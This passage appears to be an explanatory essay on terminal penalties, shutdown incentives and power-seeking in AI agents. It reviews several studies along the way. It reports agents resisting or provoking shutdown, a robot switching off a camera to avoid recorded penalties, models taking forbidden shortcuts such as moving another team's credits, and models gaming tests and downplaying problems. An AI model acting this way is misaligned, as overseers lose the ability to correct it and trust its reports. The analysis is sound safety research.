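Under the terminal penalty, the robot is not penalised for power it holds only temporarily. It can take the study key at step 5, keep the owner out of the study, and hand the key back at step 19 without any penalty. The step-by-step penalty is 0.3λ for taking the key and another 0.23λ for returning it, because returning it also changes the robot's abilities. Its value for the study goal falls from 0.8 to 0.2, out of a total of 2.6. So the usual form of AUP discourages the robot from both acquiring power and returning it, while the terminal version gives it a reason to return whatever power it has acquired.

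The terminal version also brings back offsetting. A robot that rescues a vase has more abilities than an idle robot would have, so it can avoid the penalty by breaking the vase before the end. The variant of AUP that compared the agent with one that had been idle from the start failed the conveyor-belt test in this way.

The two penalties differ most over shutdown. Suppose again that the owner reaches for the switch only because the robot is heading for the tomato seedlings. The terminal penalty gives the robot a reason to resist, as the capped future-task reward did. The step-by-step penalty compares resisting with doing nothing, which at that moment leads to shutdown. Resisting therefore counts as a gain in power, and the robot loses points for it as long as the comparison extends far enough into the future.

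## When the episode can end early

The household robot's episodes have so far all lasted twenty steps. Adding a constant to every end state therefore changed every policy's score by the same amount, so the constant's sign didn't matter. If the robot can finish early or keep going, or if its owner can switch it off, the same constant can change its behaviour.

### Putting off the penalty

Suppose the episode ends whenever the robot docks, and each step discounts later points by a factor of 0.99. The robot has already broken the vase, so it will lose 1 point when it docks. That loss counts in full if the robot docks immediately, but as only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 points if it docks 100 steps later. With a penalty of 100 points, the first step of delay saves 1 point, as much as two delivered cups earn. The robot therefore has a reason to stay away from the dock for as long as it can, and so to collect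 the spare battery and avoid its owner.

A positive terminal reward gives the robot a reason to finish early instead. Suppose an intact vase earns 100 points and a broken one earns nothing. Delivering a cup takes about four steps, and that delay reduces the discounted terminal reward by nearly 4 points, while the cup earns only half a point. The robot therefore does best to dock immediately, without delivering any cups.

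Under a penalty, a robot that has not broken the vase scores 0 no matter when it docks, so discounting gives it no reason to hurry or stall. Penalties lose this advantage once the robot has done damage, which is when its owner would want it to stop.

Without discounting, a robot can't reduce the one-point terminal penalty by delaying docking, but it can avoid the penalty by never docking. A time limit closes this loophole only if the penalty also applies when time runs out.

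### What shutdown is worth

Now suppose there is no discounting, and the owner is about to switch the robot off, which would end the episode with a score of 0. If the robot carries on, it earns 1 point from its task but has a 5% chance of breaking the vase. If breaking the vase carries a penalty of $L$, carrying on has an expected score of $1-0.05L$, so the robot prefers shutdown if $L > 20$.

| Scores | Carry on | Shutdown | Robot prefers |
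|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | 0.5 | 0 | Carrying on |
| Penalty of 100 | −4 | 0 | Shutdown |
| Penalty of 100, plus 10 points for every end state except shutdown | 6 | 0 | Carrying on |
| Penalty of 100, plus 10 points for every end state | 6 | 10 | Shutdown |
| Reward of 100 for a whole vase, nothing for a broken one | 96 | 0 | Carrying on |

In the last four rows, a whole vase is always worth 100 points more than a broken one, and only where shutdown falls on the scale differs. With the extra 10 points, a robot that preferred shutdown would instead give up as much as 6 points to prevent it. Any bonus above 4 points would reverse its preference. Rewriting the penalty as a reward raises the value of resisting to 96 points.

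The robot with a penalty of 100 has an incentive to cause its own shutdown, because it gains 4 points whether it presses the switch itself or misbehaves until its owner does. This violates one of the usual conditions for a shutdown button, that the agent doesn't try to get it pressed.

Turner and colleagues' theorem on shutdown avoidance allows shutdown, like every other state, to have any value. A designer fixes that value, often without noticing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* how it can be 0 by default. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but could not run on a real computer. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that an agent maximising its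 score treats this as a chance of entering a permanent state worth 0, although that number appears nowhere in its design.

The sign of the rewards then determines whether a version of the agent that knows its environment seeks or avoids death. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 reverses its behaviour. Martin and colleagues also find that AIXI, which has to learn its environment, comes to expect no risk of death on the path it follows, whatever the true risk, though it can still expect other actions to kill it.

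### Why a penalised robot might still resist

A large penalty doesn't guarantee that the robot will accept shutdown, because shutdown might be on the damage list. Suppose the owner wants to protect an expensive machine and adds a penalty of 10 if the robot is out of action at the end of the evening. Shutdown now scores −10 and carrying on still scores −4, so the robot gains 6 points by resisting. The third row of the table has the same figure, because taking 10 points from shutdown has the same effect as adding 10 to everything else.

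Shutdown may also stop the agent from preventing listed damage. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that early shutdown sets back any goal that requires the agent to keep operating, with an exception for agents that are unsure of their goal. Keeping the vase whole is such a goal if a visitor or a cat might break it, but a robot that only has to avoid breaking the vase itself can do so while switched off.

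Suppose visitors have a 10% chance of breaking the vase if nobody guards it and a 1% chance if the robot does. The penalty is 100, and the robot has no cups left to deliver. Its choice depends on how the designer scores an evening that ends in shutdown:

| What determines the score after shutdown | Vase whole: carry on | Vase whole: shutdown | Vase broken: carry on | Vase broken: shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
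| Nothing: always 0 | −1 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| The vase at the moment of shutdown | −1 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| The vase at the end of the evening | −1 | −10 | −100 | −100 |

If shutdown always scores 0, a robot that has broken the vase can escape the penalty by getting itself switched off. Checking the vase at the moment of shutdown prevents this, but gives the robot a small reason to stop while the vase is still whole. Checking it at the end of the evening gives the robot the same 9-point reason to resist shutdown as it has to lock the door. A capped comparison with an idle robot, under the same random numbers, would remove those 9 points, because an idle robot wouldn't have guarded the vase either.

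None of these rules makes the robot neutral about shutdown once it has a task. If the robot in the second row still had 2.5 points' worth of cups to deliver, and delivering them added no risk, it would prefer carrying on to shutdown by 1.5 points.

Owners usually stop a robot because of something it has done. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer who keeps a running total $C$ of the costs of an agent's behaviour and ends the episode at each step with probability

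$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-C}},$$

where $b$ sets the observer's tolerance. With $b=4.6$, the chance of a stop is about 1% per step for an agent with a clean record and 7% once the total reaches 2. A constant 1% chance of being stopped at each step has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99.

In this model, a stopped agent earns 0 for the rest of the episode, while an agent that keeps running earns between 0 and 1 per step, so provoking the observer into stopping it can never increase its total reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues' agents learned the observer's hidden costs from when episodes stopped. In simulated driving and simple video games, this worked better than adding a direct penalty for being stopped. But if all the rewards were negative, the same knowledge would help an agent get itself stopped.

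### Agents that stalled and agents that quit

Imitation learning experiments show that the sign of a reward can have these effects in practice. In one common method, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns more for moves that look like the expert's. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimated probability that a move is the expert's. Some versions of the method use the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and others use $\log D$, which is never positive. The agent earns nothing more once an episode ends.

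*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An agent could instead return from state 2 to state 1 before repeating the expert's route.

1. For an agent that makes this loop once, the ideal discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the move from state 1 to state 2, 0.48 for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes.
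2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77.
3. The loop earns 0.30 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.48 ≈ 1.06.

The agent scores higher for wandering than for copying the expert exactly. The loop would score lower only if the first move earned less than about 2% of what the move to the goal earns, and here it earns 63%.

The positive reward helps when the task is to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues rewarded a simulated hopping robot using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every move, so the robot earned the same positive reward at each step until it fell. Without any demonstrations, it reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. The same form of reward failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

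Always-negative rewards cause the opposite failure, because an agent that ends its episode stops losing points. A third version of the method allows both positive and negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy moves, so most rewards are negative. Agents then often learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by treating the time after the episode as a separate state and learning a reward for it, instead of leaving that reward at 0. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its task.

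These rewards apply at every step, so they aren't terminal terms, but they isolate the effect of an unscored ending. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) then tested that effect even more directly. The test environment lasts at most ten steps, and the agent can either move back and forth between two states or leave early. Staying is best in the version where every state is worth 1 point, and leaving is best in the version where every state is worth −1.

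Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same imitation method, each with 15 random seeds. Two matched the expert when staying was best but did worse than random moves when leaving was best. The third showed the reverse pattern. A good result on a task of variable length may therefore reflect a built-in bias towards staying or leaving rather than successful imitation.

They found a different problem in a program that learned rewards from comparisons between clips of behaviour. All the clips had the same length, and every state in the environment was worth the same, so the comparisons contained no information about whether a step was worth 1 or −1. The program kept its random initial reward, so some runs matched the expert while others did no better than chance.

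Language models can also determine the length of their own episodes, because an answer ends when the model produces an end marker. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on four mathematics problems that it consistently failed to solve. Every answer received a score of −0.5 at the end, and the answers grew longer as training went on. Without discounting, a longer answer didn't improve the score. Fatemi and colleagues instead trace the effect to the training algorithm, PPO, which averages its loss over all the tokens, or pieces of text, in an answer. With the usual settings, the average loss is roughly proportional to

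$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\lambda$ is a setting below 1, and $R$ is the final score minus the algorithm's forecast of it. When $R$ is negative, spreading it over more tokens makes the loss smaller. When $R$ is positive, a shorter answer gives the lower loss.

The theorem assumes that $R$ keeps the sign of the score. This assumption is weak because an algorithm that receives −0.5 every time should eventually predict it, which would bring $R$ close to 0. Another algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average score of a group of answers, so adding a constant to all the scores has no effect. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones count as negative even if their score is 0.

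The sign of the reward doesn't determine length by itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO, but grew without limit under the paper's own reward without its length penalty.

### Time limits and leftover bonuses

A time limit can also end an episode, and the agent's behaviour depends on whether it receives the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. The agent lost a point for each move but none for staying still, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent with the time input stayed put when it had too little time to reach either goal. An agent without it always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. A third agent learned as if the task continued after the cut-off,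 and it went for the 50-point goal.

Knowing how much time is left can also make an agent reckless. In another of their examples, a car is nine places from an exit that is worth 1 point. At each step, waiting in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode with no reward. With plenty of time, the car can reach the exit by waiting. With only nine steps left, waiting would get it there about 0.2% of the time, while overtaking at every step would succeed 13% of the time.

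The gamble makes sense because a crash scores 0, the same as running out of time. With a terminal penalty of 1 for crashing, the same dash would be worth about −0.3, even if the car went back to waiting after its first failed attempt to move forward.

The leftover from reward-shaping bonuses also depends on how an episode stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact amount for an episode that stops in state $s_N$ after $N$ steps:

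$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the potential and $s_0$ is the starting state. Grześ gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second goal is better, but with γ = 0.99, entering the first adds 990 points and entering the second adds only about 110. The bonuses reverse the agent's choice for any γ above about 0.1.

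If the agent can choose when to stop, even a potential that is the same in every state affects its incentives. With a potential of 10 and γ = 0.99, the first part of the formula is 9.0 after 10 steps and 3.7 after 100, so the agent has a reason to finish quickly. A potential of −10 gives it a reason to delay stopping.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no bonus for the last move, but this only shifts the problem to the states just before the goals. The standard remedy, setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode, avoids this. A state where one episode ends can still keep its usual potential in another episode where the agent passes through it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the remedy to episodes that end at different times.

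The same remedy wouldn't work for a terminal penalty, because a penalty that is always 0 at the end of the episode wouldn't protect the vase.

### Fixing the length or scoring every ending

The designer can make every episode the same length. If the robot docks at step 12, the episode continues until step 20, and the terminal term applies then. Docking early no longer changes the discount on the penalty, and a constant added to every end state again has no effect. The robot should also receive the remaining time as an input, because otherwise it can't plan for when the term applies. The extra steps slow down training, but only slightly when episodes are short.

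The owner's switch is harder to handle. If the episode continues after a shutdown, the designer still checks the vase at the end of the evening, so the robot has a reason to stay on and guard it. If shutdown ends the episode, the designer has to give shutdown its own score. A score equal to the value of carrying on would leave the robot indifferent between the two, but that score would have been 0.5, −4 or 6 in the earlier examples, and it would change during the evening.

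If episodes can't all have the same length, the designer has to give an explicit score to every way an episode can end, including a flat battery, a software crash and the owner switching the agent off. An unscored ending usually counts as 0, which penalizes an agent that expects to gain points and rewards one that expects to lose them. The designer can look for such gaps by adding a constant to all the terminal scores and recomputing the best policy. If the policy changes, the agent can still influence when, or whether, a terminal score applies.

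## What trained agents do

Recomputing the best policy shows what a perfect optimiser would do with a score. A trained robot runs on a neural network, and training adjusts that network so that behaviour that preceded a high score becomes more common. The network never receives the score as an instruction. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that reward changes how a network generalises, but doesn't guarantee that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. They still speculate that a very capable agent may come to pursue internal goals, and that different rewards would produce different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

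### Three robots with the same record

Suppose training with the vase penalty has worked. A camera checks the vase at step twenty, and the robot now takes the long way round in every episode. It may have learned to keep the vase whole, to keep penalties off the record, or just to turn left at the hallway. Two changes to the flat would tell these apart:

| What the robot learned | Vase now stands on the long route | Camera is off |
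|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase whole | Uses the hallway, vase whole | Long way, vase whole |
| Keep penalties off the record | Uses the hallway, vase whole | Uses the hallway, vase broken |
| Turn left | Long way, vase broken | Long way, vase whole |

More training in the original flat wouldn't help, because once the robot has stopped breaking the vase, the penalty is zero in every episode, whichever of the three it has learned.

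Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, describe a real case of this kind from the video game CoinRun. An agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

A robot that only has the habit of turning left has no goal that spare batteries or keys would help it achieve, so the arguments about power barely apply to it, and it also does nothing to protect the vase.

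### What the agent has to find first

An agent can learn only from scores it receives. Turner and Tadepalli compare several learning algorithms in Montezuma's Revenge, with points awarded for items on the final screen. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room. No choice of points for swords or torches can change this, because DQN never collects any of those points.

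If an algorithm can explore three more rooms, however, swapping the weights of the key and the sword can make it leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which records how to return to places it has found, to be even easier to redirect. They base this on what is known about the algorithms and ran no new experiments.

A more careful analysis covers a simpler learner, which tries out the five possible first moves, estimates their rewards and then settles on the best. The probability that it has tried all five moves converges to 1 exponentially fast as the number of trials grows. Once it has, the reassignments of the rewards that favour the other four moves outnumber those that favour climbing down the ladder by at least four to one. The counting argument therefore applies even to an imperfect optimiser, provided it has explored its options.

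The same limit applies to damage. If the robot never breaks the vase during training, it never loses the point, and training with the penalty is the same as training without it. If a listed accident happens once in ten thousand episodes and training lasts for a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that the robot never experiences it. The designer can start some episodes with the robot close to the vase, but this works only for accidents that somebody has thought of.

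Better exploration therefore helps the agent learn what the penalty covers, but it also helps the agent discover what batteries and keys are useful for. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli thought that optimal behaviour would already include staying switched on, and that the agents of the time were harmless because they could not learn long enough sequences of actions.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar ask whether the power-seeking theorems still apply to trained agents. They assume that the agent learns a goal in the form of a reward function, and that training picks this function at random from the *training-compatible goal set*. This set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

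The agent then meets a new situation, from which it can't get back to any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down. The others let it reach various *recurrent* states, meaning states to which it can keep returning. The proof goes as follows:

1. The agent visited none of these states in training, so swapping their rewards produces another goal that fits its training equally well.
2. The agent collects the shutdown reward $r_{\text{off}}$ once, but can collect the reward $r$ of a recurrent state repeatedly. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. Shutdown can be the best choice only if $r_{\text{off}}\ge V r$.
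3. If the discount factor is high enough, $V$ is above 1. With non-negative rewards, the shutdown reward must then be the larger of the two, and swapping them makes staying on the better choice.
4. If there are $n$ such recurrent states, each gives a different swap. At least $n$ times as many goals therefore favour staying on as favour shutdown.

With ten recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least 10/11 (91%) of the goals that favour either shutdown or avoiding it. The discount factor determines which states count. For states the agent can stay in, $V$ exceeds 1 up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99.

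For a terminal penalty, the assumption to look at is that no reward is negative. Suppose $V$ is 100 for some recurrent state:

| Reward for shutdown, reward per visit | Total for shutdown | Total for staying on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0.04 | 5 | 4 | Shutdown |
| Swapped: 0.04, 5 | 0.04 | 500 | Staying on |
| −5, −1 | −5 | −100 | Shutdown |
| Swapped: −1, −5 | −1 | −500 | Shutdown |

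The swap fails in the last two rows because staying on now means losing points repeatedly. If both rewards are zero, the two choices tie and the swap changes nothing. So the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to avoid shutdown if all it has learned to care about is a penalty for damage at every step.

If the agent has learned to care only about the end state, repetition no longer matters. Shutdown and every other ending count once each, and the Pac-Man count applies whether the endings' values are positive or negative, provided they are all different.

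A designer can't choose between these cases just by writing the score as a penalty. In a fixed-length episode, scoring the vase 0 if whole and −1 if broken makes the same actions best as scoring it 1 if whole and 0 if broken, so both goals belong to the training-compatible set. A goal that scores the vase at every step also belongs if it leads to the same choices. These goals lead to different choices when the agent later faces an off switch, and by then the designer's minus sign has no further effect.

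Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random seems the hardest to accept. It lets the reward of each unfamiliar state take any value, but networks generalise from features. A robot that has learned to assign low reward to broken vases in one flat will probably do the same in the next. The theorem also requires that shutdown never came up in training, and a designer can easily include it. Tarsney, who counts their paper among the power-seeking theorems, argues that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that agents in general have reason to seek power.

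### Keeping the penalty off the record

The robot that has learned to avoid recorded penalties has a reason to switch off the camera. Suppose a missing picture scores 0. Under the penalty, the long way round is worth 2 points, and using the hallway with the camera off is worth 2.5, so the robot switches it off. Under the equivalent reward, the long way is worth 3 and the hallway with the camera off is still worth 2.5, so the robot leaves the camera on. It would have to forge a picture of a whole vase to gain from tampering.

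So two scores that are equivalent for an optimiser that can't touch the camera differ in how easy they are to evade. The designer could score a missing picture the same as a broken vase, but that would give the robot a reason to guard the camera against visitors.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a wider family of such aims, centred on doing well in training and evaluation. It cites current systems that write the expected test answers into their programs or play down problems in their work. It expects fitness-seeking agents to be safer in some respects than agents with large, long-term ambitions. Developers can often give them what they want easily, each agent cares only about the score for its own run, and short episodes leave little opportunity to seize control. An agent that wants to avoid a recorded penalty fits this description well, since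 it has what it wants from the start.

The essay also describes how such agents could become dangerous:

- They do good work only where somebody might check it, which would leave unlisted damage untouched by any penalty.
- Other AI systems or people could win them over cheaply.
- One run might take up a larger goal during use and pass it on through shared memory.
- A sufficiently capable agent might find that taking control is the most reliable way to secure even a modest score.

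The last of these resembles the robot that keeps adding locks to remove the final fraction of a percent of risk. The essay calls its analysis speculative.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. The incident shows that trained agents can put a great deal of effort into finding out how they are scored. It can't show that end-of-episode scoring gave them this tendency, because nobody compared them with similar agents trained on a different kind of score. METR's investigation also didn't cover earlier incidents from training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular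 training runs reinforced the behaviour.

### A task, a rule and a shortcut

Controlled tests can separate some of these explanations. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven office-like computer tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling the control that will shut down a machine. A program checks the computer's state to see whether the model finished the task and whether it used the shortcut.

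Each model attempted each task three times under eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the counts for the baseline and the blocked procedure and the differences between the other conditions, from which the remaining counts follow:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
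| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes, with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The most informative comparison is between the two conditions that allow the shortcut, because they differ only in whether it helps. Models used it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is hard to explain as a habit of moving credits or disabling controls. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 2% to 18%.

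A review of the transcripts confirmed 83 runs as task-related shortcuts. In 74 of those runs the model had first tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the rule or the limit the rule imposed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against the user. These results fit the example of the robot that fetches a spare battery because the battery helps with the cups, and they give little support to the idea of a general drive for resources.

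Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In one task where the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 responded to a shortfall by moving 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

A model might also take a shortcut because it thinks the user would rather have the task finished than the rule followed. When the experimenters repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on three tasks, the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the rule, stating the limit in the prompt, or giving the model an approved way to report the problem each reduced this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but they suggest that giving a model an approved way to report a problem can work as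 well as reinforcing the rule.

Earlier tests of shutdown resistance have the same difficulty. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that models often sabotaged their own shutdown when it threatened to interrupt a set of maths problems, but that later analysis attributed much of this to unclear instructions. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown has to guess which instruction takes priority. If it guesses wrong, it has misread the user, and the test gives little evidence about whether it values staying on.

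### Agents with no assigned task

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simulated grid where moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. The instructions described the environment and the available actions but set no goal. The models gathered energy anyway, and when reproduction was possible, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to.

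In a harsher test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute these results to survival-related habits that models learn in their original training on text. That is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish such habits from role-play that a world of energy, attacks and death seems to call for. Behavior driven by a firm goal of survival shouldn't depend so much on one word, yet describing the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 50%.

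When the experimenters told agents to fetch treasure, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied if the path was safe, but only a third of the time if it led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in both cases. Refusing to walk into poison could also be an attempt to carry out the instruction, since an agent can't fetch the treasure if it dies on the way.

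In one study, once food was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. A terminal penalty with a short damage list leaves an agent in a similar position, with nothing more at stake, and these two models would probably choose differently among the equally good actions that remain.

### Penalties and rewards in training

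None of these experiments measures how power, resource-gathering or side effects differ between agents given a terminal penalty and agents given a terminal reward. The agents' prompts contained tasks and rules, or only a description of a world, and no one trained the agents on different end-of-episode scores to make this comparison.

A score for task completion alone would miss unauthorised side effects, such as contacting the wrong person. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of eleven models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, in which 15.2% of runs included such an effect. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the rest. Among models that finished about the same number of tasks, the rate differed by a factor of up to 4.7.

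Training can reduce harm of this kind. *RLVP* (2026) trained some models on the outcome alone and others on the outcome plus a penalty for harmful steps. On command-line tasks, the penalty cut harmful actions by a small model, Qwen3-4B, to about a sixth at the same rate of task success. But the model hardly ever succeeded in either case, so the result doesn't show that it could stay useful while avoiding harm. On simpler tasks, models trained with the penalty succeeded while avoiding harm, whereas models trained on the outcome alone succeeded but broke rules in nearly every episode.

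A terminal penalty could apply to some of this harm, because a deleted database is still missing at the end. But it couldn't train a model to read a file before changing it, because a model that guesses correctly without reading the file reaches the same end state.

The closest thing to a comparison of penalties and rewards comes from training on mathematics problems. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained two small models either by reinforcing only right answers or by penalising only wrong ones, then measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem was right. Penalties alone improved this chance for every *k* up to 256, and often did as well as standard methods that use both. Rewards alone improved it for a single attempt but reduced it for large *k*, because the model's answers became less varied.

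As with the two vase scores, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 ranks models the same way as scoring them 0 and −1. Training on the two scores can still produce different models, because training uses a limited sample of answers. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard problem and all are wrong. Reward-only training leaves the model unchanged because there is no right answer to reinforce, while penalty-only training makes all eight answers less likely.

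Penalizing wrong answers shifts their probability to other answers that were already likely under the model. The experiment measured only mathematical performance, but if a terminal penalty works the same way on a robot, the robot will break the vase less often, and its existing habits will determine which of the remaining end states it reaches. If those habits include picking up batteries and keys, the penalty won't remove them.
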